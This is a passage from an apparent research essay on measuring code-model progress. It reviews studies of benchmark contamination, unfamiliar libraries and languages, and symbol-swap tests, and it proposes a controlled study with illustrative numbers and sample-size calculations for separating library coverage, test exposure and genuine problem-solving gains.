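A training experiment by Guan and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained a small Qwen model on CRUXEval itself, and its score roughly tripled. On programs rewritten with different loops, different numbers and random variable names, the training made almost no difference. Heavy rewriting can therefore stop a model from benefiting from memorised answers, but it can also make a program harder to read. Chen and colleagues had to rule out this second effect for their disguised SWE-bench tasks.

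### Private libraries

Testing models on a company's private library rules out prior exposure more completely than testing them on a recent public release, because the private code was never on the web. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) argues that models still struggle to call the functions correctly even when they see the right documentation. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes similar failures, in which models misuse real functions or invent ones that aren't in the documentation.

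Both papers propose a form of practice as the remedy. The system in *To See is Not to Master* has a model write its own exercises for the library and then trains on them. *Learning from Execution* runs code and uses the calls that worked as examples for later tasks and the failures as warnings. This fits CodeUpdateArena's earlier finding that small models learned invented updates much better from example programs than from documentation.

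The clearest evidence that newer models have less trouble with unknown libraries than older ones comes from CodeUpdateArena, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet used invented updates far more often than the year-older GPT-4 when both had the documentation. But each update changed only one function, in a library both models knew well. A whole private library is a harder test because the model also has to learn how the functions work together.

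### The same problems in twelve languages

Programming languages vary in how much public code they have, so comparing a model's results across languages can also show how far its skill depends on its training data. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on LiveCodeBench problems in Python and 11 other languages. They kept each problem's text and converted the tests to plain input and output, so the same tests work for every language.

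On problems from February to May 2025, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python but only 2.8% in Rust, while GPT-OSS-20B solved 63.6% in Python and 61.9% in Rust. Nemotron's skill in Python barely carried over to Rust, and the Python scores alone would not have shown this difference between the models.

A gain between versions of one model held up better across languages. With reasoning switched on, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scored 15.1 points higher than the original version, both in Python and on average across all 12 languages. If better coverage of Python had caused the gain, scores in the other languages should have risen less. But the increase ranged from 2.8 points in Ruby to 24.0 in Scala, and the July version came out after these problems, so its training data may have included some of them.

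### Languages with very little public code

All 12 of those languages are widely used. FORM, which physicists use for very large algebraic calculations, is much rarer. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that without documentation, no model tested, not even the largest (GLM-5.2, with 756 billion parameters), wrote a valid FORM program for any of 100 tasks. The models' general ability didn't let them guess the rules of a language they had hardly seen.

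The result was different on another set of 32 problems, which a grader scored against a rubric. Without documentation, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of them, GLM-5.2 40.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.5%. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* attributes the difference to these problems being closer to ordinary symbolic programming and relying less on FORM's peculiarities. The newer GLM model completed only two more problems than the older one, which is weak evidence of progress.

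*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) went further and used programming languages designed to be strange. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid, and Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the documentation for each language and 80 problems.

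The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the strange languages, the highest score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, even though it could see the results of running its code and try again up to five times. With the same feedback, GPT-5.4 solved 17 of the 400 combinations of problem and language, and o4-mini, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier, solved 13, so the progress between the two models seems to have hardly helped in these languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

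However, a test can't measure progress well when nearly every score is close to zero. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have held GPT-5.4 back at its highest reasoning setting, if its reasoning counted towards the limit. A programmer who had to deliver a long Brainfuck program would probably first write a small translator from an ordinary language. An agent with the right tools could do the same, but the models were asked only for the finished code.

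When a new language is meant for practical use, an agent can learn it while working. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) proposes a system for this and tests it on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released recently. The agent explores the language a little at a time, applies what it has found and checks whether it works.

### Whether strange notation adds its own difficulty

The unfamiliar languages in these experiments may also be harder to use. Adding two numbers takes one symbol in Python and a loop in Brainfuck, so if a model fails in Brainfuck, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from a lack of training data. Sharma and Chopra accept that the languages are hard by design, and their results suggest that this difficulty matters a lot. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually followed the right general method but got the details of the translation wrong.

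The number of public projects also predicts the scores poorly. Whitespace has 125 projects on GitHub and Befunge-98 has 86, yet no model solved any Whitespace problem, and Befunge-98 had the best results of the five languages. Results differ for languages closer to Python. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Michael Wang and colleagues in which solved examples raised scores in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

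A fairer test would keep the notation and change only what it means. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with a simplified version of C by swapping the meanings of pairs of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another variant, they replaced the usual symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. Each prompt included the full rules, and the model had to work out the final values of a program's variables.

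Models that scored up to 90% with the normal rules lost as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed or the programs became more complex. Exchanging symbols gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't change the program's look or length. The ancient letters lengthened a typical hand-written program from 81 tokens to 142, so some of the loss in that test may come from the notation.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tests the same two changes on a different task, predicting a program's exit code (the number it returns when it finishes). On hand-written programs, median accuracy fell by 19 points when symbols exchanged meanings and by 32 points with unfamiliar symbols, as the notation objection would lead us to expect.

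One of the strongest models showed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost only 2 points with unfamiliar symbols under one way of writing the rules and 10 points under the other. Since its average loss over both changes was 15.2 points, it must have lost about 24 points when familiar symbols swapped meanings. It learned new notation from the prompt quite well but had much more trouble overriding meanings learned in training. If library functions work the same way, a strong model given the documentation should handle a new function better than a familiar one whose arguments have changed places.

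## A study that would separate the explanations

Each test so far deals with only one or two of the three explanations. Comparing changed functions with unchanged ones doesn't rule out memorised answers, and a new task may still need a library version that only the newer model has seen. One study could combine the tests by varying four things:

- the model (an older or a newer one from the same developer)
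- the interface (stable or evolving)
- the documentation (supplied or withheld)
- the task's publication date (before both models' cutoffs or after both)

That makes 16 combinations. The researchers need four sets of tasks, and each model tries every task with and without the documentation.

The study should use evolving functions that changed in the year or so before the older model's cutoff, so that tasks from before that cutoff can include them. The older model's training data will contain little code that calls these functions, and the newer model's will contain more. Functions that changed between the two cutoffs should show a larger coverage effect, but they can appear only in the new tasks, so the study should analyze them separately.

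The models should have no tools in the main runs, because an agent can read the installed package, and withholding the documentation from it would make little difference. Repeating the study with agents would then show how much of any coverage effect remains in ordinary work.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the newer model's gain over the older one in different conditions. Each column assumes that only one explanation is true.

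| Comparison | Library coverage | Test exposure | Better problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving or stable interfaces, no documentation | Larger gain on evolving | About the same | About the same |
| With or without documentation | Smaller gain with it, on evolving interfaces | Little change | Same gain, or larger with it |
| Old or new tasks | About the same | Smaller gain on new tasks | About the same |
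| New tasks, stable interfaces, with documentation | Little gain | Little gain | Most of the gain remains |

To equalise how much models have trained on tasks like those in the test, researchers could fine-tune open models on the same material before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. They usually can't do this with commercial models, so some of what looks like better problem solving in those models may come from training on similar tasks.

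### A worked example

Suppose the study produces these invented success rates.

| Tasks | Interfaces | Documentation | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Stable | No | 60 | 74 | 14 |
| Old | Stable | Yes | 62 | 76 | 14 |
| Old | Evolving | No | 40 | 66 | 26 |
| Old | Evolving | Yes | 57 | 71 | 14 |
| New | Stable | No | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| New | Stable | Yes | 57 | 65 | 8 |
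| New | Evolving | No | 36 | 56 | 20 |
| New | Evolving | Yes | 52 | 60 | 8 |

An ordinary benchmark resembles the old tasks without documentation. If half its tasks use evolving interfaces, the newer model gains 20 points, the average of 14 and 26. Providing documentation reduces the gain on evolving interfaces by 12 points and doesn't change the gain on stable ones, so coverage accounts for 6 of the 20 points. Switching to new tasks removes 6 points from each gain, so exposure accounts for another 6. Better problem solving could explain at most the remaining 8 points, if the documentation and the new tasks fully removed the other two effects.

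If only a tenth of the benchmark used evolving interfaces, the total gain would be 15.2 points and coverage would account for 1.2 of them.

The study also provides a second estimate of coverage. On new tasks without documentation, the gain is 12 points larger on evolving interfaces than on stable ones, which matches the 12 points that documentation removes. In real results, the two estimates might differ. If documentation removed only 7 points, the other 5 could come from example code that documentation can't replace, or from general ability that helps more with evolving interfaces.

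### Why the parts may not add up

If the other results stayed the same but the newer model solved 52% of the new tasks with evolving interfaces and no documentation, its gain there would be 16 points instead of 20. On evolving interfaces, documentation would still remove 12 points of the original 26-point gain, but switching to new tasks would now remove 10. With the 8 points that remain after both changes, the parts would add up to 30 points, which is more than the original gain.

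The extra 4 points come from counting some tasks twice. For example, the newer model may remember a published answer that calls a function correctly without having properly learned the function. Documentation removes this advantage because the older model can then write the call too, and a new task removes it because there is no answer to remember.

The shares depend on which change we make first, as in the earlier split between coverage and reasoning. Coverage gets 12 points and exposure gets 6 if we supply the documentation first, but coverage gets 8 and exposure gets 10 if we switch to new tasks first. The researchers should therefore separately report the 4 points that coverage and exposure share.

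If the newer model is better at using documentation, an interaction can also hide part of the coverage effect. A small extra set of tasks about functions that changed after both models' training cutoffs would measure that advantage.

### How many tasks the study needs

Detecting an effect as large as the 6.6-point extra gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 takes many tasks. If a model passes a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$. The scores Cipollone and colleagues reported give these four variances.

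| Model and interfaces | Success rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, stable | 0.838 | 0.1358 |
| GPT-5.1, evolving | 0.716 | 0.2033 |
| GPT-5.4, stable | 0.920 | 0.0736 |
| GPT-5.4, evolving | 0.864 | 0.1175 |
| Sum | | 0.5302 |

With $n$ independent tasks in each of these four cells, the extra gain has a variance of $0.5302/n$. Its standard error is the square root of that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for $n$ gives

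$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5302}{0.066^2} \approx 955$$

So the study needs about 950 tasks in each cell, or roughly 3,800 in total. The true requirement may be a little lower, because the reported scores average several measures, some of which give partial credit, and the pass-or-fail formula tends to overstate the error of such scores (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

Giving both models the same tasks lowers the number considerably. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores and partly cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two models' variances and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the variance of the difference on one task is

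$$v_A + v_B - 2\rho\sqrt{v_A v_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the study needs about 500 stable and 500 evolving tasks, or 1,000 in total instead of 3,800. Even if GPT-5.4 solved every task GPT-5.1 solved, which is the highest correlation these success rates allow, the study would still need about 360 of each.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction on real data. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, testing both models on the same questions cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Several common sample-size calculators assume separate questions for each model, and Kotawala warns that multiplying their answer by $1-\rho$ gives only about half the number needed. In one example, it gives 515 questions when 1,028 are needed.

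Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable. In an example by Miller, using ten answers instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the variation between a model's answers to the same question usually matters more than the choice of questions.

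Ten tasks about the same function provide much less information than ten tasks about different functions. Miller found that standard errors on a reading test became about three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Offsetting an increase that large would require nine times as many tasks, so the study should include hundreds of different functions and cluster its standard errors by function or library.

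Detecting an effect half as large, 3.3 points, takes four times as many tasks. Testing whether the extra gain on evolving interfaces differs between old and new tasks takes about twice as many tasks in each set for an effect of the same size, because it compares two uncertain estimates. A first study with 500 tasks in each of the four sets could measure the main effects reasonably well but would probably miss a 4-point overlap like the one in the example.

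That first study would still need 1,000 tasks from after both cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points out that the latest models' cutoffs are in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of new tasks. An older pair, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, is more practical because by December 2026 there are 15 months of tasks from after GPT-5.4's stated cutoff, which neither model should have seen in its main training data.

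Some of these tasks could come from projects that had to adapt to a new library version. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes DepBench, which is built from library updates that bots proposed and maintainers merged. The agent gets the project as it was before the update and an instruction to upgrade, but can't see the programmer's repair or the tests. DepBench includes only tasks where the upgrade causes the test failure. It is a good source of tasks with evolving interfaces, but tasks with stable interfaces would have to come from elsewhere.

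### VersionExec

The closest existing prototype is VersionExec, the benchmark from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* that runs BigCodeBench tasks in paired environments. The paper searched BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks for ones whose reference solutions depend on libraries that had changed. The two environments have different versions of 13 libraries, such as pandas 1.3.5 in one and 2.0.3 in the other.

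They then had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks without any extra information and dropped those where its code passed in both environments, which left 316 tasks. They used GPT-5.4 only for this filtering, and the published results cover three other models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each of the three solved on a single try.

| Model | Older versions | Newer versions | Older, with documentation | Newer, with documentation |
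|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7 | 34.8 | 25.3 | 36.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 35.6 | 40.4 |

Without documentation, all three models scored about 10 points higher with the newer versions. The models may know those versions better, but the builders started from the newer environment and downgraded it, so the tasks and tests may also suit that environment better. Documentation helped the two larger models by about 4 points with the older versions and made little difference with the newer ones. A search program chose the documentation, so these figures may understate how much the right pages would help.

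Most failures had little to do with missing functions. Of 737 failures without extra information, 413 were programs that ran but failed a test's check, and only 97 came from a name or attribute that Python couldn't find. Some of the 413 may reflect functions whose behaviour changed. But the paper's proposed method, retrieving the library's own source code, barely changed the number of programs that ran but failed a check, which was 420.

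The filter is partly responsible, because it removes tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in both environments but keeps those it failed in both, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to library versions. It would also bias any comparison with an older model against GPT-5.4. A better rule would keep a task only if a known correct solution for one environment fails in the other.

VersionExec lacks a control group of stable interfaces, an older and a newer model from the same family, and tasks from after the models' cutoffs. The control group would be the easiest to add. In their study of library versions, Wang and colleagues report that 813 BigCodeBench tasks import at least one outside library, so several hundred candidates remain for the control group.

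### Controls

Both models need the same prompts, tools and limits on time and output. The prompts should also state the same date, because *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the date in a model's hidden instructions can affect its test results. The effect could be larger in this study if a model infers from the date which library version is current.

Library versions must also stay fixed. Wang and colleagues built a fresh environment for every run, so packages left over from one task couldn't affect another. When a model didn't name a version, they installed the latest one available in February 2026. Otherwise, runs in March and June could use different versions of the same library.

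Matching difficulty is harder. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored only 1.6 points higher on questions about periods its training data might have covered than on questions about later periods. The paper does not treat this gap as a limit on the effect of contamination, because the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard.

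A third model could help if its training ended before anyone published any of the tasks. A difference between its scores on the old and new tasks couldn't come from remembered answers, so it would suggest that one set is harder. The model must be able to solve a fair share of both sets.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, show why such a baseline matters. They gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Some models whose training data ended before most of the quarters scored as high as 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. These models had apparently learned general patterns about dates and periods. Anyone comparing newer models with pure guessing would have mistaken those patterns for memory.

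The study would need models that overlap in ability on both sides of a benchmark's release date, and including many models doesn't guarantee that. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) sorted models by whether their training cutoffs came before or after a benchmark's release. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models had a cutoff early enough to be unexposed. With 69 models, the few unexposed ones were much weaker than the rest, and two ways of averaging gave effects in opposite directions. The estimate became stable only when the two groups overlapped in ability.

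The size of the extra gain depends heavily on the scale used to measure it, so the researchers should also choose the scale before seeing the results and match stable and evolving tasks on the older model's success rate.

Finally, the study needs models with disclosed training-data cutoffs, preferably for every stage of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining data ends in September 2025 but whose later training data runs to May 2026. Even published dates can be hard to confirm. The same paper found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen or Z.ai models, while *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research tasks, lists dates that it attributes to those developers.

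*BioStudyBench* also shows how to apply a cutoff strictly. It uses only papers that appeared after the latest stated cutoff of any model tested, and excludes 95 candidates because earlier drafts were already public. A coding study would need a similar search for early versions of each fix.

### Training identical models on different data

Even with all these controls, a comparison of two commercial models can't show what the older model would do with only its library knowledge updated. Their developer could find out by training models on data that ends at different dates, while keeping the model size, amount of text, share of code and later training the same.

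In a fuller version, the developer would train four models, one for each combination of two data cutoff dates and two training methods. One model would have old library knowledge and the new training method, a combination that no comparison of released models includes. The developer could also remove only the pages about recent versions of a few libraries, so that other changes in the web don't affect the result.

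Outsiders have run smaller experiments on the age of training data, but none provides this test for working code. Li and colleagues also retrained a model from scratch with seven different end dates, but gave the later models more text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models with 1.3 billion parameters and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, all trained on the same amount of text, about 100 billion tokens. Each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a type of data-centre chip, which a well-funded university group could afford.

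Models that small would write few working programs, but researchers could check whether they give the right function name a higher probability than its outdated predecessor. This test would need many functions. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared models with successive cutoffs on outcomes that fell between those cutoffs, they had only 16 to 20 questions per comparison, too few to show an effect of the size they were looking for. LibEvoBench has thousands of functions, so a coding version of that comparison should be much more precise.

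Outsiders can measure coverage directly when a model's training data is open. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) notes that OLMo 2's full training data is indexed, so researchers could count how often each function appears in it. Such counts are more reliable than a cutoff date. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the central bank documents in that data stop in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

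For commercial models, outsiders have to look for signs of memorization instead, such as whether a model can complete a test problem from its beginning. *How Much Is Left Matters* warns that failure to do so is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the problem. Some models showed strong signs of contamination, but models fine-tuned from them recalled almost nothing.

The most practical experiment for outsiders is to continue training an open model that can already program. *When to Review* (2026) uses suitable data, with older code from repositories that existed before January 2022 and newer code from repositories created after July 2024. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the older code and another on the same amount of newer code, after removing anything that resembles the test tasks. They could then train two more copies the same way, with reworded test tasks added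 to the training data.

Running the tests on all four copies would measure coverage, exposure and their overlap in a model whose training the researchers control. It would also show whether the comparisons available for commercial models give the right answer when the answer is known, but not how much of GPT-5.4's gain came from newer data.
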